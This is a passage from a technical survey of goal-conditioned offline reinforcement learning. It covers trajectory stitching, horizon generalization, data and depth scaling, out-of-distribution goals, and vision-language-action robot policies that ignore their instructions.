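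Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, find waypoints by running an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on a graph of states, instead of learning to choose them. To build the graph, they first use backups to learn a map in which the straight-line distance between two states represents the number of steps between them. They then merge nearby states from different trajectories into a single node and add edges between nodes that are a short distance apart.

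The table gives success rates in percent over five test goals per maze. The graph-search scores come from Baek and colleagues, and the others from Zhang and colleagues. GCIVL uses value backups with a single policy and no waypoints.

| Robot and maze | Imitation | GCIVL | HIQL | Diffusion subgoals | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 52.6 | 32.6 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 98.1 |
| Ant, large | 1.8 | 5.0 | 63.6 | 51.8 | 96.3 |
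| Ant, giant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 88.3 |
| Humanoid, medium | 26.2 | 31.8 | 73.8 | 73.2 | – |
| Humanoid, large | 4.2 | 5.0 | 19.2 | 19.8 | – |
| Humanoid, giant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 35.2 | – |

GCIVL does about as badly as imitation, even though backups can solve the problem in principle. This is probably because value errors do more harm when the goal is far away. Waypoints help because each value comparison then covers a shorter distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HIQL beats their method in some mazes because HIQL's backups pass information between trajectories, while their waypoint model depends more on the transitions it was trained on.

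### Missing data or the wrong learning rule

Coverage can refer to the pairs of starts and goals in the data or to the individual steps between them. The stitching datasets clearly lack pairs, which lowers performance. In Baek and colleagues' runs, HIQL reached 67.3% in the giant ant maze after training on long trajectories and 1.0% after training on short ones.

The data did contain nearly all the necessary steps, because graph search succeeded 88.3% of the time in that maze with the same short trajectories. Graph search joins the trajectories explicitly, and its success suggests that most of the failure in the ant mazes comes from the learning rule. The cause is less clear in the giant humanoid maze, where the best score in the table is 35.2%. The data there may lack some necessary steps, or no method may have used them well enough yet.

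Removing data eventually causes any of these methods to fail. Zhang and colleagues kept a random tenth of the long trajectories in the large ant maze. These still passed through 85% of the locations in the full dataset, but success fell from 92.0% to 52.8% with diffusion subgoals and from 87.8% to 19.4% with HIQL. Covering most of the locations is evidently not enough. The smaller dataset also has fewer examples of each local movement and fewer places where trajectories meet.

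With four boxes on the grid, there is a more basic coverage problem, because the agent reaches arrangements of boxes that it has never seen. A better rule for joining trajectories would help only if it also kept the agent in arrangements it has seen. Otherwise the agent needs training data from the unseen arrangements, or a network that can act sensibly in them without that data.

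## Goals farther away than any in training

Short trips are much easier to learn than long ones, and an agent that has practised them all over a maze has practised every part of the route to a distant goal, even if it has never made the whole trip. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) define horizon generalization as success on distant goals after training only on near ones. They prove that an agent can have this property in full, provided that it handles near goals perfectly everywhere.

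### Steps as a distance

The proof needs a measure d(s, g) of how far g is from s. The measure is zero only if s and g are the same state, and it obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

In other words, a route through w can't be shorter than the best route. A distance with these properties is called a quasimetric. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ in each direction. For example, a robot might drop off a ledge in one step but need fifty to climb back up.

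Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric called the successor distance. Let p(g | s) be the expected time a policy spends at g after starting from s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The distance is

d(s, g) = min_π log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

Suppose nothing in the world is random and the best route to g takes k steps. Then p(g | s) is γᵏ times p(g | g), so the distance is k · log(1/γ), a fixed amount per step. With γ = 0.95, it is 0.51 at ten steps and 5.13 at a hundred. A step towards the goal shortens the distance by 0.05 at any range, whereas its effect on the value shrinks as the goal gets farther away. (A network's errors in d may of course also grow with distance.)

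To act on this distance, the agent picks the action a with the smallest d(s, a, g), which is the distance to g if the first action is a. Myers and colleagues call this rule a quasimetric policy.

### The same action for the goal and the waypoint

Many systems help a policy with a distant goal by giving it a nearer waypoint first. In the proof, a planning operator chooses the waypoint:

PLAN(s, g) = argmin_w [ d(s, w) + d(w, g) ]

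By the triangle inequality, the smallest possible sum is d(s, g), so the operator returns a state on a shortest path. A policy has planning invariance if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

An agent with this property turns the same way whether its goal is the far end of the maze or a doorway on the route there. Adding a planner therefore doesn't help, because the agent already acts as it would with one.

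Quasimetric policies have planning invariance, except possibly when actions tie. If w lies on a shortest path to g, the best first move towards w is also a best first move towards g. On an open grid, several first moves towards g may be equally good, and only some of them are also best for reaching a particular w. Myers and colleagues therefore prove only that some way of breaking ties makes the policy invariant.

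### Proof by doubling

Suppose a quasimetric policy acts optimally for every pair of states less than c apart. If a goal g is less than 2c away from a state s, some state w on a shortest path from s to g is less than c away from s, so the policy already takes the best action towards w. By planning invariance, it takes the same action towards g, which is also optimal for g. The same reasoning applies at the next state, so the policy is optimal for every pair less than 2c apart. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, then 8c, and eventually to every pair of states.

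The argument fails without planning invariance. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is perfect for goals up to H steps away but takes a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away, a failure that cannot be detected from its behaviour on the nearer goals.

The base case is the demanding part because the policy must be optimal for near pairs everywhere, including around every state that might serve as a waypoint. The theorem covers unseen pairs of familiar states, but Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that are themselves unseen.

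On the half table, the strip where the two people's areas overlap is 10 cm deep, so any two points less than 10 cm apart lie in the same person's area. If we treat centimetres as steps, an arm that pushes optimally between all such points satisfies the base case with c = 10 cm. The theorem then covers both the 50 cm push along the front edge and the 20 cm push from the front area to the back, although the second was an unseen pairing rather than a long distance. It doesn't cover a target 10 cm left of the midline, because the arm has never practised even a short push there.

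Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the result is, in one sense, trivial. Any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, and ordinary Q-learning already uses this fact. Getting a trained network to have this property is harder.

The policy in the theorem minimises the true successor distance, but a trained network has only an estimate, and the triangle inequality alone doesn't make that estimate correct. In a long corridor, for example, the estimate could equal the true number of steps up to 3 and stay at 3 for anything farther. This obeys the triangle inequality, but if the goal is ten steps away, both neighbouring states look equally far from it, and the agent can't tell which way to go. When the short distances are right, the inequality stops the network from overestimating long ones, but something else in the training has to stop it from underestimating them.

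### How quickly success declines

Real agents are imperfect at near goals, and their errors build up with distance. Myers and colleagues describe this with a single number, η. They assume that the agent always succeeds within some radius c₀, and that each doubling of the distance multiplies the success rate by η. After n doublings, the success rate is ηⁿ.

If the agent always succeeds at goals up to 10 m away, reaching 80 m takes three doublings of the distance. Its success rate at 80 m would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 with η = 0.8 and 0.5³ = 0.125 with η = 0.5.

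They also define the agent's reach, which is the area under the curve of success against distance, measured in units of c₀. In the worst case, success across each band of distances is as low as at the band's far edge, so the reach is

1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η), for η < 0.5

The reach is 1.125 for η = 0.1, 3 for η = 0.4, and infinite for η = 0.5 or higher. At exactly 0.5, each band is twice as wide as the last and the agent succeeds half as often in it, so every band adds 0.5 to the reach.

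An infinite reach has limited practical value because real mazes are finite and the agent may rarely reach distant goals. With η = 0.5, for example, it reaches a goal 1,024 times as far as c₀ only about once in a thousand attempts.

It also depends on η staying the same at every doubling, which may be optimistic. Suppose a trip consists of separate legs, and the agent completes each leg with probability 0.9. It then completes two legs 81% of the time, four legs 66% and eight legs 43%. The ratios between these success rates fall from 0.90 to 0.81 to 0.66, so each doubling reduces success by a larger factor than the one before, and the total reach is finite. An agent that can recover from its mistakes should do better. Even so, a good ratio at one distance is weak evidence about the ratio at much longer distances.

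### Mazes, an ant and a humanoid

Myers and colleagues first tested these ideas in a small maze where the agent could store a table with one number for every pair of states. A random policy collected 3,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, and only 14% of start-goal pairs occurred together in one trajectory. One agent used the average travel times in these data as its distances. Another started from the same travel times but repeatedly replaced each one with the shortest sum of travel times through any intermediate state, until nothing changed. This procedure, called path relaxation, turns the table into a quasimetric.

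The agent with the quasimetric table showed almost perfect horizon generalization, and giving it waypoints didn't improve its success. Path relaxation works well here because it only lowers estimates, and in a maze without randomness, a recorded travel time can be longer than the shortest possible time but never shorter. A neural network can also underestimate travel times, which relaxation can't correct.

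The next test used neural networks and contrastive reinforcement learning. This method trains a critic, a network that scores actions, to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states in other trajectories. The score for a state, action and goal then reflects how likely the goal is to follow. Myers and colleagues compared three designs for the critic:

- An ordinary network computed the score from all the inputs together, with no built-in notion of distance. It had the weakest horizon generalization of the three.
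- In L2 critics, one network encoded the state and action, another encoded the goal, and the score was the straight-line distance between the two codes. Their η was about 0.5.
- A quasimetric critic obeyed the triangle inequality by construction. Its η was about 0.8.

Agents whose critics had a higher η also tended to keep more of their success when they acted without waypoints, as the theorem would suggest. But the comparison includes only five agents in a single maze, and they differed in their training losses as well as their architectures.

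A random policy was the exception. It ignores the goal and so acts the same for any waypoint, which gives it perfect planning invariance, yet it was poor at reaching distant goals. It also often failed at near goals, so it didn't satisfy the base case. Planning invariance can help a policy reach distant goals only if the policy can already reach near ones.

Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on starts and goals at most 10 m apart, and tested it on goals farther away. Some agents still reached some of the goals beyond 10 m, but less reliably than nearer ones. Both the learning algorithm and the critic's architecture affected how much the success rate fell, and no method generalized perfectly.

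They repeated the comparison with an ant in a large S-shaped maze and with a simulated humanoid, again training within 10 m. They computed η from success at 5 m and 10 m, at 15 m and 30 m, and at 25 m and 50 m. The first pair lies within the training range, so it measures how success declines over familiar distances. The other two pairs lie beyond that range and test horizon generalization. In both environments, the quasimetric critic generalized better over distance than the L2 critic.

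### A thousand times more data

Distant goals can be hard even when they are within the training range. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data would solve this problem. They generated up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, the benchmark with the stitching mazes. They removed test goals that might lie outside the training distribution, so their results don't show how agents do on goals farther away than any in training.

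In one task, a robot arm had to press buttons to solve a 20-button version of the puzzle Lights Out. A standard method with one-step value backups succeeded 17% of the time with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. With a billion transitions, it solved one of the five test goals 79% of the time and never solved the other four. Using networks with up to 591 million parameters improved some results but wasn't enough to master the tasks. Transformers and lower learning rates didn't solve the problem either.

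Park and colleagues attribute much of this failure to errors that accumulate through value backups. They showed this in a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states where one action in each state is correct and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so none were unfamiliar. As the chain got longer, a deep Q-network with one-step backups got worse much faster than one with 64-step backups. The one-step network's estimates were about as consistent with one another as the 64-step network's, but they were much farther from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

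A backup over n steps replaces the one-step rule with

Q(sₜ, aₜ, g) ≈ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ, g)

where aₜ₊ₙ is the policy's action in the state n steps later. With n = 50, a value needs two such links to travel a hundred steps, compared with a hundred links for one-step backups, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The cost is that the estimate relies on the recorded actions in between, even if they were poor. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, show in a small grid how a fixed backup length can hide a good early move behind a later penalty, and they propose learning the length instead.

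Long distances also make the policy harder to learn, because the right action for a far goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues therefore tried two-level policies that pick waypoints, as HIQL does. At each step, their own method, SHARSA, generates 32 possible waypoints, picks the one with the highest value, as estimated with multi-step backups, and uses a policy trained by imitation to move towards it.

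The table gives Park and colleagues' success rates in percent after training on a billion transitions.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation with waypoints | 27 | 5 | 4 |
| One-step backups | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Multi-step backups | 0 | 71 | 36 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 |

More data did help once the method shortened the horizon. On the 20-button puzzle, SHARSA scored 0% with a million transitions and 95% with ten million. The high scores on this puzzle also show that the data were sufficient, so the standard method must have failed mostly because of its learning rule.

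The evidence from the cubes is less clear. Park and colleagues checked the coverage of their data by showing that standard methods can solve the task with two cubes. But eight cubes have far more possible arrangements than two, and no method averaged more than 36% on them with any amount of data. A lack of useful data may be part of the problem.

The fourth task was a giant maze for a humanoid. A fifth of the way through training on a billion transitions, agents trained with multi-step backups succeeded 82% of the time, and those trained with one-step backups succeeded 5% of the time. Agents trained with contrastive learning, which uses no backups, averaged 62% but varied widely between runs. With ten million transitions, contrastive learning reached 88% at the same stage. At least in this maze, an agent can therefore reach distant familiar goals without an explicit mechanism for shortening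 the horizon.

These results make failures beyond the training range harder to interpret. If an agent trained on goals within 10 m fails at 50 m, the cause may be the unfamiliar goal input or the length of the trip. To separate the two, one could train a second agent on goals up to 50 m away and test it at 50 m. If it also fails, the first agent's failure is at best weak evidence of an entangled goal encoding.

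### Deeper networks

Larger networks helped Park and colleagues' value-based agents little, but deeper networks helped much more in a different setting. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive learning to train agents that collected their own data. Most earlier work used networks of two to five layers, while they used up to 64 in most experiments and up to 1,024 in a few. The deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times as well as shallower ones on simulated movement and manipulation tasks.

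One experiment tested goals farther away than those in training. An ant trained in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart. At test time it had to reach three goals on the other side of the wall, the nearest 4 units from the start. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 layers sometimes reached even the hardest goal.

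The maze spans 6 units, so this is about twice the training distance, in a single maze. The agents may also have practised on longer distances than the experimenters set. Wang and colleagues placed starts and goals at most 3 units apart in training, and state that this kept the test pairs out. But contrastive learning treats any later state in a trajectory as a goal, so an agent that wandered farther than 3 units could have created longer training pairs. Deeper networks tend to explore more widely, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

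Another of their mazes suggests why depth helps. The agent had to start by moving away from the goal to get around a wall. A critic with 4 layers gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between, while one with 64 layers gave scores that followed the corridor. Straight-line distance badly underestimates the route around a wall, but it obeys the triangle inequality and is accurate for short trips along a corridor, so a quasimetric architecture alone doesn't rule out the shallow critic's kind of error.

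A deeper network didn't make up for missing data. In another experiment, a deep and a shallow network both learned from data that one agent collected. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. A shallow collector explored less, and both learners then did about equally badly. This fits the condition in Myers and colleagues' theorem that the agent must have mastered short trips throughout the maze.

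The benefit of depth also seems specific to contrastive learning on data the agent collects itself. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helps contrastive learning on the fixed datasets of OGBench, where networks with 4 layers often did best. Agents trained with temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers, even when they collected their own data.

### Waypoints at test time

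If the policy is reliable for short trips, a planner can split a long trip into short ones without retraining the policy. The policy then only receives goals at distances it was trained on. Graph search succeeded in the giant ant maze this way.

Each waypoint has to be close enough to fall within the agent's training range. In their small maze, Myers and colleagues chose a state about halfway to the goal and repeated the choice at every step. But if an agent trained on goals within 10 m has a goal 80 m away, the halfway point is 40 m away, still far outside that range. Splitting the route once is enough only for goals up to about twice the training distance. For farther goals, the planner has to split the halves again or search a graph whose edges are all short.

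Short edges also guard against errors in the learned distances. A planner minimises the total estimated distance, so it favours routes whose length the network underestimates. Suppose the real route takes 100 steps, and the network wrongly estimates that a state behind a wall is 30 steps from both the start and the goal. The planner chooses that state over a correct halfway point, because 60 is less than 100, and sends the agent into the wall. If the graph only connects states with an estimated distance of a few steps, the planner uses the estimates that are probably most accurate. A false short edge through a thin wall can still make the route impassable.

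Policies with two levels avoid the search. The lower network receives a nearby waypoint, but the upper network still receives the final goal and may handle it badly if the goal is farther away than any in training. Park and colleagues' tests don't show how serious this problem is, because all their goals were within the training range. Graph search largely avoids it, since it only needs distances from the final goal to the states around it.

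An agent might eventually do without the planner. Myers and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which agents used waypoints while collecting their training data. After training, they did about as well without waypoints as with them. The experiment didn't separate near goals from far ones, so it is only indirect evidence for horizon generalization. But it suggests that the way an agent collects its data can produce planning invariance without a special architecture.

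Waypoints don't help if the agent can't make the short trips between them. A random policy acts randomly whatever waypoint it receives, and an ant that falls over on its way to nearby goals will also fall over on its way to waypoints. Graph search also needs recorded states along the whole route. For a block target well to the left of the table's midline, the data contain no block positions near it, so the planner has no waypoints for the last part of the push.

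## Goals in a region the training data never reached

If a robot arm's training data contains only pushes that stayed on the right half of the table, its policy has to extrapolate to reach a target on the left. Yang and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark to test this situation by moving the start, the goal or both into a region the training data doesn't cover.

### Nine task groups and 17 altered tasks

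In eight of the benchmark's nine task groups, a simulated robot arm reaches for a point or pushes, lifts or slides an object to a target. In the ninth, a robot hand must bring two fingers together at a given position. Each group has one familiar task and one to three altered ones, for a total of 26 tasks, 17 of them altered.

The data came from an agent that had already learned the tasks with hindsight relabeling. To vary the data, it acted with added noise and sometimes at random. Yang and colleagues then discarded every trajectory that left a chosen region, such as the right side of the table or a 15 cm radius around the starting position. For the hand, they kept all the data and widened the range of test goals instead, so its "far" goals may not be strictly outside the range of the training data. The datasets range from 200 trajectories for reaching to 20,000 for sliding. Each score in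 the table is a success rate in percent, averaged over the tasks, with 200 random goals per task and five training runs.

| Method | How it learns | Familiar tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| GCSL | Imitation with relabeling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| DDPG | Value learning with relabeling | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| CQL | The same, with lowered values for unfamiliar actions | 68.7 | 46.5 |
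| GoFAR | Weighted imitation without relabeling | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation with relabeling | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| GOAT | WGCSL with more value networks and an extra weight | 90.3 | 67.9 |

Yang and colleagues designed GOAT. A variant with a different value loss did slightly better, with success rates of 91.2% on the familiar tasks and 70.9% on the altered ones. Success on familiar goals is a poor guide to success elsewhere. GoFAR and GOAT are only 7 percentage points apart on the familiar tasks but 27 points apart on the altered ones.

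Comparing left with right is the best test of unfamiliarity, because a left-to-left push is roughly the mirror image of a right-to-right push and should be about as hard. GOAT succeeded at 95.9% of right-to-right pushes and 61.1% of left-to-left pushes, while plain imitation fell from 78.9% to 20.9%. In lifting, GOAT's success rate fell by only 9 percentage points.

An unfamiliar start lowered success nearly as much as an unfamiliar goal. GOAT succeeded in 76.0% of pushes when only the start moved to the left and 69.3% when only the goal did. These pushes cross the table, so they are longer on average, which probably explains some of the drop.

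Distance mattered far more in some tasks than in others. With the gripper, GOAT reached 97.6% of far points and 100% of near ones, but it slid a puck to only 29.0% of far targets, compared with 76.9% of near ones. The gripper can reach a far point mostly by repeating moves learned in training, but the arm has to hit a puck harder to slide it far, and Yang and colleagues had removed every trajectory in which the puck went far. GOAT therefore seems to have lacked a skill it needed. But long shots also need more precision, and GOAT already missed nearly a quarter of the near targets, so the scores alone can't show which problem caused the failures.

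### Why pessimism keeps an agent inside its data

Pessimistic methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) guard against overestimated values. CQL does so by adding a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss:

α · [average Q over actions with high estimated values − Q of the recorded action]

Minimising this penalty pushes down the values of tempting but unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. The constant α sets its strength.

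The penalty can also make the agent avoid the correct action. In Yang and colleagues' point task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle, and most recorded trajectories lead to its upper half. If a new goal lies ten steps below the centre and γ = 0.95, moving down first has a value of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Moving up first and then turning back takes 12 steps and has a value of 0.54. Training has lowered the value of downward moves from the centre because they were rare in the data. If a penalty of just 0.1 carries over to the new goal, the value of moving down falls to 0.50 and the agent goes up.

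Imitation has no such penalty, and in this task a simple rule that fits the upper half also works in the lower half. After training on ten clean expert trajectories, plain imitation reached 67% of goals around the whole circle and 45% on a circle twice as large, while CQL reached 39% and 1%. Yang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 5, and none got CQL above 9% on the larger circle.

Noise in the data helped CQL and hurt plain imitation. With 50 noisy trajectories, CQL rose to 84% and 75%, probably because the recorded actions covered more directions and so fewer actions counted as unfamiliar. Plain imitation copied the noise and fell to 57% and 10%.

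Results on the robot tasks gave some support to the same explanation. One method trains several value networks and subtracts c times their disagreement from their average estimate. Raising c from 5 to 7 improved the success rate on the familiar tasks from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered it on the altered ones from 43.1% to 39.4%.

But pessimism can't be the main reason for failure in general. CQL did about twice as well on the altered tasks as DDPG, which uses the same kind of value learning without the penalty. CQL also kept most of its success at lifting, with 91.9% from right to right and 83.5% from left to left. The best variant of GOAT also uses pessimistic value estimates. It trains its value networks with expectile regression, a squared loss that weights overestimates more heavily than underestimates. Pessimistic value estimates therefore seem compatible with reaching new regions, as long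 as the policy doesn't choose its actions by avoiding everything unfamiliar.

### A bound on the loss from new goals

Yang and colleagues also approach the problem through domain generalization, the study of how a model trained on some distributions performs on another. They ask how much value a policy loses compared with an expert when the test pairs of starts and goals come from a new distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most

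2R_max/(1 − γ)² · [ L + E + D + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m) ]

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and the four terms in the brackets are as follows:

- L is the imitation loss, the average difference between the trained policy and the policy it imitates, measured on the training data.
- E is the difference between the imitated policy and a true expert, also on training pairs. It is large if the people or agents who recorded the data acted badly.
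- D is the distribution shift, D = 2 · sup_J |P_test(J) − P_train(J)|, where J ranges over all sets of start-goal pairs. It is zero if training and test pairs have the same distribution.
- The square root is the error from having only m samples. It grows with |Π|, the number of policies the learner could have chosen, and shrinks with more data.

New goals increase only D, because the other terms don't depend on the test pairs. If half of the test targets lie on the left side of the table and no training target does, D is at least 1. If all of the test targets lie there, D is 2, its maximum.

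At that point the bound is useless as a guarantee. With the discount factor from the experiments, γ = 0.98, the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000 · R_max. A policy can lose at most R_max/(1 − γ) = 50 · R_max in value, so the bound is informative only if the terms in the brackets add up to less than 0.01. The proof in effect assumes that the policy could be completely wrong wherever it has no data. It doesn't account for how a network extrapolates, which is what matters for a target on the left.

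The bound can still help identify what to improve. Since the test distribution is unknown, Yang and colleagues prove that the worst-case D is smallest when the training pairs are spread uniformly over all possible pairs. They therefore propose giving rare training pairs more weight. Reweighting evens out the data within the training range but can't extend that range, because it multiplies each pair's probability and so leaves pairs with zero probability at zero. If reweighting helps with goals on the left, it must do so by changing how the policy extrapolates.

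### How GOAT weights its examples

GOAT imitates recorded actions after hindsight relabeling, but gives each example its own weight:

w(s, a, g) = u(s, g) · exp(βA(s, a, g)) · k(A)

The advantage A = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g) measures how much better an action turned out than the value network predicted. Yang and colleagues set β to 2, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −0.5. This weighting favours good actions in noisy data.

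The factor k goes further and nearly removes the weaker examples. For most tasks, it eventually leaves only the top fifth of examples at full weight and multiplies the weights of the rest by 0.05. This helps when the data contain several ways to reach a goal. If some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages them may steer into the obstacle.

The last factor, u, is larger when the estimates of five separately trained value networks differ more for a start-goal pair, which tends to happen where data are rare. It stays between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most double one pair's weight relative to another's. The pairs it gave more weight also tended to have goals farther from the start, which may be why it helps, since the altered tasks often involve longer distances. In a separate test, giving more weight to nearby goals slightly improved WGCSL on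 the familiar tasks but lowered its success on the altered ones from 62.1% to 59.5%.

Yang and colleagues added the components to plain imitation one at a time. Success on the altered tasks rose from 21.7% to 28.8% with relabeling, then to 53.1% with the advantage weight, 62.1% with the selection of good examples, and about 63% with several value networks. The uncertainty weight brought it to 67.9%, and expectile regression to 70.9%. Together, the steps after the advantage weight raised success by nearly 18 points on the altered tasks but by less than 3 on the familiar ones.

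All of these agents learned from the same recordings with the same network architecture, so a failure outside the training range doesn't show that the data lacked the necessary information. When the recordings contained only low lifts, plain imitation succeeded at 3.0% of high lifts and GOAT at 71.9%. A version of GOAT that estimated values directly from the recorded transitions, without considering the actions its own policy would take, nearly matched the original at low lifts (99.1% against 99.8%) but succeeded at only 17.5% of high lifts.

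### Practice on the rest of the table

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues pretrained agents on right-to-right recordings, then trained them to push and lift over the whole table. This second stage used DDPG with relabeling, without the old recordings. Most pretrained agents learned faster than one with random initial weights, and the agent pretrained with GOAT learned fastest. Agents pretrained with CQL improved slowly, and those pretrained with plain imitation and relabeling did about as well as the one with random initial weights.

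Yang and colleagues suggest that the value networks carry over useful information, which would explain why an agent pretrained without a value network gains so little. The experiment shows that GOAT provides a good starting point for new regions. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents had lacked a skill or misread the goal, because they practised at the new goals.

### Robot policies that follow written instructions

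Since 2023, researchers have tried to improve extrapolation with bilinear networks and with shifted copies of recorded trajectories. Many roboticists have turned to much larger policies that receive their goals in words. One such policy, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It usually starts from a model trained on images and text from the internet and then learns from robot demonstrations.

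Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out that LIBERO tests a policy on its training tasks, with the same instructions and objects and only tiny changes in where the objects start. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a policy succeeds within its training range.

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, while keeping every task feasible. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. Success rates fell sharply when objects were moved or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

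OpenVLA and π0 failed once an object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4 units. The arm typically reached for the object's old position. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still closed the gripper where the bottle used to stand.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, report milder losses than Zhou and colleagues. They tested ten models under seven kinds of change and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Changing the layout of objects lowered success from 97.1% to 77.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, and from 94.2% to 70.4% for π0. But these averages include scenes that only gained extra objects, which hardly affected several of the models. Moving the target object lowered success much more. Differences in how far objects were moved may also explain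 some of the gap between the two studies.

Starting the arm in an unfamiliar pose hurt performance even more than changing the layout. π0's score fell to 6.6%, although the instruction and objects were unchanged.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories from more varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views and from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed layouts, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. These gains come mostly from widening the training range, so they are weak evidence of better extrapolation. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead expresses the policy's actions in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, rather than in fixed world coordinates. It reports success rates of 66.0% with new starting poses and 82.1% with changed layouts, compared with 46.2%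 and 74.2% for the best of the original models in Fei and colleagues' benchmark.

### Whether the policies use the instruction

A robot that reaches for the old position might be following its instruction badly or not following it at all. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with a meaningless string of letters, and the arm made nearly the same movements as before. Fei and colleagues changed the target named in the instruction to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object.

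The most detailed figures come from Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They wrote new, feasible instructions for 50 tasks in LIBERO scenes and counted how often a policy completed the new task and how often it did the scene's original training task instead. They also tested the policies on the original tasks with the instruction removed. The table gives average success in percent.

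| Policy | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: completed new task | New instruction: completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

These policies can use language, and they evidently learned to do so where they needed it in training. In one part of LIBERO, all the tasks share a single scene, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. There, π0.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time with instructions and 10.2% without them, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% to 10.0%. However, Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenVLA-OFT and saw a large drop only on long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

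*APT* (2026) explains why training often leaves them without that need. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action is limited by how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If each scene appears with only one task, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a policy that ignores language can fit the demonstrations perfectly. With ten equally likely tasks in a scene, H(ℓ | v) is log 10 ≈ 2.3, and ignoring the instruction can raise the training loss considerably. *APT* argues that when ignoring the instruction raises the loss only slightly, gradient descent tends to find the policy that uses only images because it is simpler. The inequality itself proves only that the increase in loss is small.

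A benchmark with this property can't measure whether a policy follows instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

Many of the new instructions are out-of-combination rather than out-of-support, because the scene is familiar and the named object often is too. Moved objects are closer to the target on the left half of the table. A policy that uses the instruction can still fail with moved objects, because it may use the instruction only to select a remembered movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes this shortcut from doing the scene's usual task regardless of the instruction. A policy that selects remembered movements could respond correctly to every training instruction and still reach for where the named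 object used to be.

Some failures on new instructions are not due to missing skills. When Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the training task but kept the new instruction the same, average success across the three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could do many of these tasks once the familiar object was no longer there to attract them.

Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the policy. At each step, they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

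a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), with ω > 1

π0.5 touched the correct object in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%. When a separate network trained only on images supplied the action without language, those rates rose to 46.3% and 21.7%, but π0.5 still completed the original training task more often than the one in its instruction.

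## More objects than in training

The arm on the half table trained with one, two or three blocks. If a user adds a fourth block to the right half and gives it a nearby target, an ordinary network may have no way to take the goal as input, even though the goal requires no unusually long push and no visit to an unfamiliar region.

### A fixed slot for every block

An ordinary network takes a list of numbers of fixed length. For three blocks, the list contains the state of the arm, u, then the state of each block, then the target of each block:

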